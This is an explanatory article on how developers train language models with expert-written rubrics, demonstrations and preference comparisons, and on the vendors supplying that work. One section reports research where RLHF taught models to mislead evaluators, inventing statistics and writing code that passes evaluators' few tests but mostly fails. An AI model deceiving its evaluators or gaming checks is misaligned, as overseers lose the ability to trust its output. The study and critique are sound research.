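# Domain experts' rubrics and demonstrations in the post-training of language models

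## Comparisons, demonstrations and rubrics: three ways to tell a model what is good

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay physicians, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write example answers and scoring criteria, then use both to train their models. This is part of *post-training*, which follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text and shapes how it answers and acts. From about 2022 to 2024, developers relied mostly on paid raters, who did not need to know the subject, to judge which of two or more answers was better.

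The first stage, pre-training, teaches a model to predict the next *token*, a word or a piece of one. Developers use enormous amounts of text (30 trillion tokens for the model that Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes), and the model picks up a great deal of knowledge from it. But predicting text is a different task from helping someone. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had released in 2020, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. They wrote the request in French. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, which was a reasonable guess at what comes next on a page of writing exercises, but not the story they had asked for.

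### One request, three kinds of evidence

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether their landlord may keep the deposit. The chatbot's developer needs someone to provide evidence of what a good answer is.

A *comparison* requires the least from the person giving it. The model writes two answers, and a crowd worker (a paid rater not hired for professional knowledge of the subject) picks the better one. The worker doesn't have to explain the choice, or know housing law to judge an answer about it. The developer learns only that this person preferred one answer to the other.

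A lawyer can also write the answer herself. She might explain that a landlord can usually deduct unpaid rent and the cost of damage but not of ordinary wear, that the deadline for returning the money depends on where the tenant lives, and that the tenant should ask in writing for an itemised list of deductions. The developer trains the model to reproduce this answer, called a *demonstration*, token by token, hoping that the model will answer other requests in the same way. A demonstration holds far more information than a comparison, but it is only one of many good answers, and it doesn't show which sentences matter legally and which the lawyer could have left out.

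Or the lawyer can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging any answer to the request. Teachers have long marked essays this way, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into four categories: essential, important, optional and pitfall. The lawyer's rubric might use them as follows.

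- Essential: makes clear that the rules depend on the state or country, and asks where the tenant lives if the tenant has not said.
- Essential: distinguishes damage from ordinary wear.
- Important: advises the tenant to request an itemised list of deductions in writing.
- Optional: keeps to a few short paragraphs.
- Pitfall: suggests withholding the last month's rent to make up for the deposit, with no warning that this could lead to eviction.

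Many differently worded answers could satisfy this list. To train on it, the developer typically has another language model, called a model judge, check an answer against each criterion, and then combines the verdicts into a single number.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tradeoff between rubrics and comparisons. A rubric records why an answer got its score, but its author has to anticipate everything that will matter. In a comparison, a lawyer can judge one brief more persuasive than another without having to define persuasiveness, but nobody can later break that judgment into parts or reuse them on the next brief.

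The form of the data doesn't depend on the expertise of the person who provides it. Yang and colleagues had practising attorneys both score answers against rubrics and compare answers on the same 30 legal tasks, which yielded 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. A crowd worker can also check an answer against a rubric, and a language model can write the rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model drafts the criteria from the question and a reference answer, which serves as the standard for that question. Expert data and rubric data are easy to confuse because the industry adopted both at about the same time, but evidence that rubrics work well doesn't show that experts have to write them.

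For some requests, a developer doesn't need a person to judge each answer. A computer can run a program the model has written, or compare its answer to a sum with the known result. A reward based on such an automatic check is called a *verifiable reward*. Microsoft AI also uses these checks for simple instructions, such as a request to respond in a single paragraph or in fewer than ten words. A program can count the words in an answer to the tenant, but it cannot establish whether the advice is sound. Rubrics extend reward-based training to open-ended requests like the tenant's, but according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the training then depends strongly on whatever does the checking.

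### How comparisons become a score

Training will produce thousands of different draft answers to the tenant's question, and having people compare them all would cost too much. The usual solution is to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers the workers would have chosen. It takes a request and an answer and returns one number.

The link between those numbers and the workers' choices is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

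P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two answers to the same request, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for them, and P is the predicted probability that a worker picks A. The sigmoid is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, P is 50%. If A scores one point higher, P is about 73%, and if A scores three points higher, it is about 95%. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, because P depends only on the difference between the scores.

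To train the reward model, the developer shows it pairs that workers have judged. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the worker's choice. If the model gave A a 73% chance and the worker picked A, the penalty is 0.31. If the worker picked B, the penalty is 1.31, and training raises B's score and lowers A's. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict the workers' choices.

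The developer can then have the original model write answers, score them with the reward model, and train the original model towards answers that score higher. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because a model trained heavily on an imperfect score tends to produce answers that score well without being better.

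r predicts the choice that a certain group of people would make under certain instructions. Nothing in the formula refers to housing law. r will tend to be higher for sound advice if the workers can recognise it, but higher for a confident tone if that is what they mostly respond to. If lawyers made the comparisons, the same formula would predict the lawyers' choices.

### InstructGPT's labelers

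The paper by Ouyang and colleagues describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and is the best public record of the earlier practice. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it called labelers, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. To screen candidates, the researchers checked whether they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers much as the researchers did, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement, and how well they wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. The criteria did not include knowledge of law, medicine or any other profession.

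Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, about nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree, but none had a doctorate. Three quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

These labelers wrote demonstrations as well as ranking answers. The training set held demonstrations for about 13,000 requests, most of which the labelers had made up themselves. Half of the demonstrations for labeler-written requests were no longer than 18 tokens, or about a dozen words. For another dataset of about 33,000 requests, mostly from OpenAI's customers, labelers ranked four to nine answers per request from best to worst. Ranking produces many comparisons at once, since an ordering of four answers contains six pairs and an ordering of nine contains 36. OpenAI collected only one labeler's opinion for most comparisons. Where it collected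 several, labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

The labelers also used something like a rubric. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 and marked yes or no on eleven items, such as whether the answer followed the instruction, made things up or gave harmful advice. But the items were the same for every request, and the researchers used them to describe how their models behaved, while the reward came from the rankings.

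Some labelers might have skipped the tenant's question, since OpenAI generally told them to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. For those who went ahead, the instructions for the final evaluations listed legal advice as a high-stakes area, in which they should not trade truthfulness for helpfulness. In borderline cases, the rule of thumb was to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. Anyone can answer that as a customer, but a customer may not notice that an answer has the deadline wrong.

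The method worked very well by its own measure. Labelers preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, still call RLHF the dominant way of fitting language models to human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted their model to the preferences of one particular group of people, and they did not claim that it was the right group to ask.

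### What has changed since

Demonstrations have been part of the method from the start. The changes since about 2024 are in who writes them, how hard the tasks are, and how much training relies on rubrics.

Josh Dzieza reported on one of the newer projects for The Verge and New York Magazine, in an article that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 republished as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). A former journalist and content marketer, whom he calls Katya, took a job with the data vendor Mercor and found several hundred people working on the same assignment. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took hours. That is much more work than writing a dozen-word demonstration, though the comparison is rough because the projects had different purposes.

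According to Chen and colleagues, rubrics were used mainly to evaluate finished models up to 2023, then to guide training, and later as a source of reward. Yang and colleagues now describe rubrics and comparisons as the two dominant kinds of supervision for post-training where no automatic check exists.

Developers still use comparisons alongside other methods. Microsoft AI trains its model with a combination of a reward model built on human preferences, model judges and verifiable rewards. Its reward model is a variation on the one above, and scores an answer by the probability that it would earn the top quality mark, a 5. In *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, the company calls human preference data a direct signal of whether better benchmark results mean a better experience for users. For style, it got better results from model judges that gave a coarse mark of 0, 1 or 2 than from rubrics specific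 to each request. Some researchers combine comparisons with rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), people's comparisons of research reports supply the main training signal for a model that writes rubrics.

This is a change of emphasis, but its size is hard to establish from outside because laboratories rarely publish the proportions. Microsoft AI's report is unusually detailed. In the stage that merges three specialist models into one, 56% of the examples concern science, mathematics and coding, 11% tool use and other agentic work, and 33% general helpfulness and safety. These shares are grouped by what the examples teach, so they don't show who was behind them. The specialist models generated the examples, so any human contribution came earlier. The report mentions expert-written prompts and material from vendors, but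 *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, a summary of the release, lists the full set of datasets and data providers as undisclosed. Other developers often disclose less. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, among others, as suggesting that rubrics matter in large-scale training, and the evidence seems to support no stronger claim.

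Research papers are good evidence of how the methods work and what they do in experiments, but most public information about who does the work comes from journalism and from vendors describing themselves. The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering* reports that Scale AI, Toloka and Turing have moved from low-cost raters to highly skilled specialists. It quotes Turing's chief executive, Jonathan Siddharth, on how such data will make a model better than a physicist. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because his company sells the data. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor has tens of thousands of experts and places them with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. That is reasonable evidence that the laboratories buy this work in bulk, but it doesn't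 show how much of the work ends up in a finished model. The people who do the work can seldom tell either. Katya's managers, for example, called the company whose model she was training only "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for.

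## Why comparisons by non-specialists stopped being enough

Developers have said little in public about why they turned from crowd workers to specialists. OpenAI has described part of the problem, more detail appears in research papers, and much of the rest comes from companies that sell specialists' work. Four reasons appear in these sources. Crowd workers miss errors in work they could not do themselves. Training on their ratings can teach a model to give answers that only seem right. Automatic checks worked so well for code and mathematics that developers wanted something similar for other work. And developers began selling models to professionals, who expect work that meets professional standards.

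### Errors that raters miss

A crowd worker can easily miss a wrong deadline in an answer about a rental deposit. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* explains that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its mistakes became subtler and harder for the people comparing its answers to spot. An earlier OpenAI post, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, gives two examples of errors that are hard to find, bugs in a codebase and factual errors in a long essay, when a person has to catch every one.

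Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested raters on planted errors. They took 40 questions that needed no special knowledge, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each. Some answers were correct, and others contained factual errors, misspellings or bad grammar. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 377 American crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 people whom Wu and Aji call experts judged a sample of the same pairs.

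Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Elo is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with a lead of 174 Elo points equal to one point of reward-model score. When crowd workers judged accuracy alone, short answers with several major factual errors were rated 955 and short correct answers 963, which implies that the correct answer would win 51% of the time. The experts' ratings were 787 and 1040, which implies 81%. When asked simply which answer was better, crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors (1025) above short correct ones (970). The experts didn't, but even they preferred a long answer with one minor error (1137) to a short correct one (1029).

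The study is better evidence about care than about knowledge. Its experts were people with a master's degree in any subject from an English-speaking country, and they judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs. They seem to have read more carefully, but nobody needs a degree to doubt Floga, so the result doesn't prove that developers needed specialists. Workers who miss errors this plain will probably miss a wrong legal deadline too. Wu and Aji didn't test whether a lawyer would catch it in the two minutes or so that each expert spent on a pair.

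Crowd workers also disagree with one another. Researchers often measure agreement with *kappa*, a statistic that corrects for chance, so 0 is what chance alone would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reports a kappa of only 0.07 for Mechanical Turk workers and 0.85 for experts. The real gap is smaller than the difference between these figures, because the experts' agreement was measured after they had reconciled their differences, which the crowd workers had no chance to do. Crowd workers who had done more of the task did it better.

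### What training does with those errors

Missing an error in one comparison does little harm, but training a model to win such comparisons can reward it for hiding errors. Suppose raters approve every correct answer, 90% of answers with a subtle error and 10% of answers with a crude one. Correcting the crude errors would raise the model's approval rate on those answers by 90 percentage points, while replacing them with subtle errors would raise it by 80. If hiding an error is easier than correcting it, the model will tend to learn to hide errors, even though nobody intended that.

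*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests for this effect in two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, so they could count the evaluators' mistakes. Thirty-five people from Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it.

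The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a reward model that had learned either from earlier evaluators' judgments of the same kind of argument or from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare two models' answers. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

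| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier evaluators | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent at least as much time checking the trained model's work, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and taking slightly longer on its programs. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence. In one answer about academic publishing, it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. One of its programs passed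 every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier model's attempt.

The reading results should be discounted heavily, however. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the study's code for their ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to 482. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage. The model therefore usually couldn't find the answer and the reward models couldn't check it, so the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

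Chandna and his co-authors then reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, and let both the model and the reward model read the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, the code had also cut off about a third of the problems, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result.

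Wen and colleagues replied in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*. They argued that many training setups shorten text, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. The second point fairly describes much rating work, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. Readers of the original paper could not have known about either choice.

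The programming result holds up better under criticism than the reading results, and even the critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Nobody has measured well how large the effect is in a competent developer's training. The corrected run also complicates the usual argument for specialists, because its reward model learned from ordinary preference data, yet training with it still made the language model's answers more accurate once both models could see the text.

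Wen and colleagues also did not show that specialists would have resisted being misled. The students could program, and most of the people on the reading task read or wrote for a living, but they lacked time. When a data vendor pays a specialist to spend hours on one request, the developer gets knowledge, time and written criteria together, and these studies can't show which of the three matters most.

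### The appeal of an automatic check

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which for a program meant passing all of its tests (34 on average). The models got better at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. The two-test reward was also automatic and didn't depend on raters' taste, but it failed because it checked too little.

Rewards of this kind helped models improve quickly at mathematics and programming, where a developer can check millions of answers without asking anyone's opinion. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes comparisons as the method developers use when there is no right answer, as when someone has to say which of two poems is better. Much professional work falls between these cases. The tenant's question has right and wrong answers, but no program can check them, and a developer who relies on comparisons is treating the question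 as if it had no right answer.

A rubric treats an answer more like a program, with each criterion as a small test. *Rubrics as Rewards* and related research had this explicit aim, so the motive is well documented, at least among researchers. A rubric with only a few easy criteria leaves as much unchecked as a reward that runs only two tests on a program. Writing better criteria requires knowing what a bad answer might get wrong, which is a reason to ask a lawyer to write them for legal questions.

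### Selling to professionals

OpenAI's early labelers settled borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive as a customer. The rule is sensible for members of the public with everyday questions. It works less well for a law firm, whose lawyers will either notice a wrong deadline or risk being held responsible for missing it. A developer that wants to sell to the firm needs to know what lawyers will accept.

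Professional standards can differ from lay ones even where the facts are not in doubt. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts, crowd workers and three language models answered the same 21 questions about the conversations, such as how far the supporter had dismissed the other person's feelings. Median agreement (kappa) was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd.

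The crowd workers also gave higher average marks than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. One supporter had written "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts saw as brushing the person's feelings aside. Kumar and colleagues report four crowd workers' readings of this reply. One agreed with the experts, while the others took it as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more, or showing understanding.

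This gap is harder to attribute to carelessness than the one in Wu and Aji's study. In one of the datasets, the crowd workers had an hour's training and still fell short of the experts' level of agreement on a simple question, whether the reply tried to explore the person's feelings. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the crowd may have put in less effort. They also found that on most of the questions they could check, crowd workers came closer than experts to the ratings of the people who had asked for support, though this could be because crowd workers and support seekers both rated generously. The crowd was therefore a poor guide to the experts' standard, but not necessarily to other standards.

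Kumar and colleagues asked for ratings, but developers mostly collected comparisons. In the public dataset MultiPref, crowd workers and experts compared the same pairs of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it holds 10,461 pairs with four judgments each, two from crowd workers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that the four raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.268.

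To find out why, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disagreements. Length played a part in 38% of them, ambiguous requests and different ways of refusing in 20% each, and errors in the answers in only 14%. In one pair, raters had to choose between 356 words and 53 words of advice on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, a choice that specialist training probably wouldn't settle.

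The figure for errors probably understates the problem, because if all four raters miss an error, they may well appear to agree. Zhang and colleagues also pooled the experts with the crowd workers, so their percentages don't show whether the two groups wanted different things.

Disagreements over taste cause trouble for a reward model even when the raters are well qualified. Developers usually keep only the majority's choice, so a three-to-one split gets the same training label as a unanimous verdict. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a three-to-one split should produce a score gap of about 1.1 points, which corresponds to a 75% chance that a rater prefers the majority's choice. A unanimous verdict pushes the gap wider without limit. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted similar gaps for divided and undivided pairs, even when trained on every individual judgment.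 Writing the preference into a rubric might help, as the lawyer did by requesting a few short paragraphs, because anyone could then at least see that someone had made a choice.

### Tasks where crowds match experts

Alfter, Lindström Tiedemann and Volodina (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions*, studied which Swedish phrases learners find hard. They showed participants four phrases at a time and asked for the easiest and the hardest. Those two choices are enough to settle five of the six pairwise comparisons among the four phrases. The participants were 27 people who had learned Swedish as a second or foreign language and 23 professionals, such as teachers and researchers, three of whom specialised in the European scale of language levels.

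All the groups ranked the phrases in nearly the same order. Across the three sets of phrases, the learners' rankings had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.95 with those of the main group of professionals, and 0.81 to 0.93 with those of the three specialists, where 1 would be an identical order. Professional training seems to have added little for this task. But the learners had struggled with Swedish phrases themselves, which arguably makes them experts on what is hard to understand.

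Crowds also did well at labelling hostility to immigrants in TikTok comments in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026). A specialist relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them. Agreement was 96.3% where the crowd had been unanimous and 71.8% where it had split. A developer could save money by keeping the unanimous labels and paying a specialist only for the rest. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one specialist and 120 comments, but the higher agreement on unanimous labels is clear enough.

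In both cases, the judges already had most of the information they needed. Learners remember which phrases confused them, and a TikTok comment is short enough to read in full. The tenant's answer is different, because the relevant law is neither in the text nor in most people's memory. The corrected reading experiment fits the same pattern, since the reward model improved the answers once it could check them against the passage.

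Averaging also works better on tasks where most raters are right. If five raters each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, because the wrong answer looks better, the majority will be right about 32% of the time, and adding raters would make it worse. Alfter and colleagues averaged many judgments from people who were mostly right. Kumar and colleagues averaged crowd workers' ratings of empathy, but this didn't close the gap with the experts, probably because the crowd workers erred in the same direction. Agreement among non-specialists is therefore good evidence about whether a comment is rude, but weaker evidence about a legal deadline, which they might all get wrong.

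### How well the record supports each reason

Raters' difficulty in spotting errors is the best documented of the four problems. OpenAI described it in its own product, and a company has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of its own training method. But in both posts OpenAI responded by training models to point out flaws to the raters, so the posts don't show that it hired specialists because of the problem.

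Training could in principle teach models to look right without being right, but the best-known experiment gives a poor estimate of the size of this danger. The wish for something like an automatic check is well documented in research, but it explains the move to rubrics better than the move to specialists, because a language model can write a rubric too.

The commercial reason is plausible and probably important, but much of the public evidence for it comes from people with something to sell. On its sales page *Expert Preference & RLHF Data*, for example, Terac offers experts' judgments of competing answers, with their reasons and rubric scores, and promises that these will give reward models a signal grounded in the field. The page is good evidence that vendors still sell comparisons and now have experts make them, but not that the experts' comparisons produce a better model.

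A fifth reason, which vendors of human data have less cause to mention, may be that language models became better than crowd workers at some of the crowd's own work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares the two on text-coding tasks from 14 research papers, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement much like kappa. Agreement with the human coders averaged 0.329 for models and 0.199 for crowd workers, and was higher for models in 11 of the 14 papers. Neither average is high. But *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* puts the cost of labelling with a model at a hundredth to a thousandth of that of paying people, so a model would not need to be much better to replace them.

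Models don't outperform crowds on every task. On the TikTok comments, the specialist agreed with a model's labels only 75.8% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the crowd's, partly because the model found references to immigrants in comments too short or vague to support them. Still, a developer that can get ordinary labels from a model for almost nothing has more reason to spend its budget for human work on people with knowledge the model lacks. No developer has confirmed this explanation, but it would account for why spending moved to specialists even though crowds remained good at some tasks.

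## How specialists are hired and what they produce

A developer usually orders expert data after finding that its model does something badly. If the model is weak at chemistry, the developer pays a data vendor to find chemists. The chemists write tasks until the vendor has a full batch, then wait while the developer trains on it and looks at the results. The developer may then ask for more, ask for something slightly different, request only organic chemists, or go to another vendor. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), the investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine that includes Katya's story, describes this pattern and is probably the fullest public account of the work. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

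### What the developer orders

*AI 数据公司凶猛* (Huang Xiaoyi and Wang Zhaoyang, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes how one team decided what data it needed. The team divided its model's work into a tree of more than 20 basic abilities and 80 or 90 specific uses. Its researchers then added data branch by branch and ran experiments to see which abilities improved. Another team told Huang and Wang that 10,000 to 100,000 examples, if they are good enough, can make a model quite capable in a narrow field.

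Developers seem to choose which professions to cover first largely by economic value. OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work, covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Huang and Wang report that OpenAI and Anthropic move through fields such as finance, law and science roughly in order of economic value. A developer may therefore pay for legal data long before it pays for data on tenants' most common questions.

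The vendor typically delivers a task, an environment in which the model can attempt it, and a way to judge the result. For the tenant's question about the deposit, the task is the question, the environment is just the conversation, and the answer is judged with a rubric. A task that involves using software needs a much more extensive environment.

### Finding the specialists

Katya found Mercor through a link in a LinkedIn post from the company Crossing Hurdles, which advertised copywriting jobs from $45 an hour. Her interview was on camera with an AI called Melvin, which used a male voice for specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

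According to Contrary Research, a site that profiles private companies, Mercor's AI interviews were designed as 20-minute structured video assessments. Prolific, a British platform, asks lawyers for verifiable professional experience and then gives them a 10-to-15-minute skills test. OpenAI's early screening checked whether candidates ranked answers as its researchers did. The newer checks can probably establish that someone is a lawyer, but they seem less likely to show whether she can write clear criteria for other people's answers, a skill lawyers don't ordinarily practise.

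Interviews conducted by AI cost vendors very little, so vendors have no reason to limit how many people they interview. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three, which Dzieza describes as a fairly normal ratio. The job market also helps vendors. Handshake, which runs a job-search platform for people early in their careers and also recruits people to train AI, found in August 2025 that postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per posting had risen by 26%.

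A large pool of applicants may not include the right experts. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told Huang and Wang that building a network of experts has become difficult. Mercor now needs to see how an engineer connects a customer-management system to a company's other tools, as well as whether the engineer writes good Python, because the tasks and the scoring have to come from that kind of work.

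### Writing one item

Suppose a developer orders questions about housing law that its current model gets wrong. The lawyer probably can't use the tenant's question as it stands, because a recent model is likely to answer it well. She might add that the landlord sold the building halfway through the lease and that the new owner denies receiving the deposit. If the model still answers correctly, she might add a subtenant, and she keeps adding complications until it fails.

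Workers call such a request a *stumper*. Developers want them because a model learns little from tasks it already does perfectly. Stumpers are hard to write, partly because models fail where people don't expect them to. Dzieza writes that they can solve advanced physics problems and then tell someone to change trains between lines that don't connect. One worker with a master's degree in linguistics used to submit three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025 he was lucky to manage one, because the model found the right papers for whatever obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended.

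Choosing tasks this way skews the data toward questions that a particular model failed at a particular time, which may have little in common with what tenants usually ask. This makes sense for fixing weaknesses, but success on these questions is poor evidence of how well a model handles ordinary ones.

Once the model has failed, someone writes the rubric. The lawyer's list for the original question had five criteria, which would be short by current standards. Huang and Wang were told that some tasks have 40 or 50, and a few have more than 100. ExpertEval, a collection of 3,213 cases that the Chinese vendor UniPat built from the judgments of medical, financial and legal experts, averages about 22 criteria per question. The price goes up with the number of criteria, so a vendor has some reason to split one requirement into several. If the lawyer's point about ordinary wear were split into three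 criteria, it could count three times unless someone adjusted the weights.

A worker also writes the reference answer, or "golden output". On some projects the expert explains every step that led to it, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Vendors call this a *reasoning trace*. The lawyer might start by noting that the rules depend on the state, then work out which owner was responsible for the deposit on the day the lease ended, and only then turn to the deductions. The developer can train its model to imitate these steps as well as the answer. But the lawyer is reconstructing her reasoning in a voice that isn't hers, and the trace may be tidier than her original thinking.

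In Dzieza's account, some people write rubrics, others grade those rubrics, and others use a finished rubric to score a chatbot's answers or to write the golden output. The golden output on landlords may therefore come from a lawyer who never spoke to the person who wrote the rubric.

### Simulated workplaces

A single question can't test whether a model can do a job that involves reading old emails, checking a calendar and finding the right version of a spreadsheet. To test this, Mercor has groups of lawyers, bankers, consultants, teachers or human-resources managers do what it calls *world-building*, in which they play colleagues at an invented firm. Mercor gives them email accounts, calendars and chat apps, and they produce a hundred or more documents about a project, such as a mining company's plan to enter the data-centre business. One worker told Dzieza that this took several 16-hour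 days.

A second team receives the slides, meeting notes and forecasts, and looks for requests that a model working inside the invented firm can't handle. For each one it finds, it writes a rubric and a golden answer, as for any other stumper. Workers at this level don't know how many such firms exist, but they have seen names like Management Consulting World No. 133.

Software has to connect all these documents. Huang and Wang give the example of a boss who writes only that he wants help arranging to see someone in Shanghai next week. The model has to find out from messages who the person is, check the calendar for conflicts, and book the trip. If it sends an email, the software must update the simulated firm's records. The software must also restore everything to its starting state before the next attempt. Many vendors still deliver static material, in which a person has worked through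 the task once and marked each step in advance. A model that takes different steps may get no sensible response.

Some vendors buy the records of real companies that have failed. Humanlaya, a Chinese firm, looks for bankrupt companies that had about 100 people at their peak. Mercor instead bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, an announcement by Mercor's chief executive (Foody, 2026). Real records are more faithful than invented ones, but they show what an employee did and seldom why, so vendors still need experts to supply the reasons.

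### Checks and delivery

Programs can do some of the checking. If the model has to enter invoices into an expenses system, a program can compare the amounts and dates. It can also confirm that an email left the outbox, though not that the right person received it with the right attachment, unless someone thought to test for that. Whether the boss will like his itinerary is a question for a rubric. (How a developer turns a checked rubric into a reward is a matter of its own.)

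People check the rest, and they miss some errors. This happens even in programming, where tests are easiest to write. Huang and Wang report that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, after it examined 138 of them and found substantial faults in 59.4%. Stumpers are especially prone to such errors. When a model fails the lawyer's question, the question may be hard, or her rubric may include something the law doesn't require.

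Buyers run their own tests after delivery. According to Huang and Wang, Chinese developers have begun to calculate what they gain from each purchase, and they train models with and without a vendor's data to see whether it makes a difference. Some found the data messy and blacklisted the supplier. This comparison is probably the strictest check in the process, but it tests a whole batch at once and can easily miss one bad rubric.

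A developer may turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by changing their form. It then doesn't need more items of the same kind, so the vendor moves on to another branch of law. Mahapatra said that Mercor makes some datasets for only one laboratory and sells others to several. One group of lawyers could therefore influence the models of competing companies without knowing that any of them was a customer.

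### The vendors

Mercor started in 2023 as a jobs platform that matched overseas engineers with technology companies, and changed course when AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Its payments to professionals have grown quickly. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from November 2025, puts them at over $1.5 million a day. Moneywise's *Workers are treated like cattle*, citing a later Bloomberg report, puts them at more than $2 million. By the summer of 2026, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors what it said was more than $4 million a day, according to Lora Kelley's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star.

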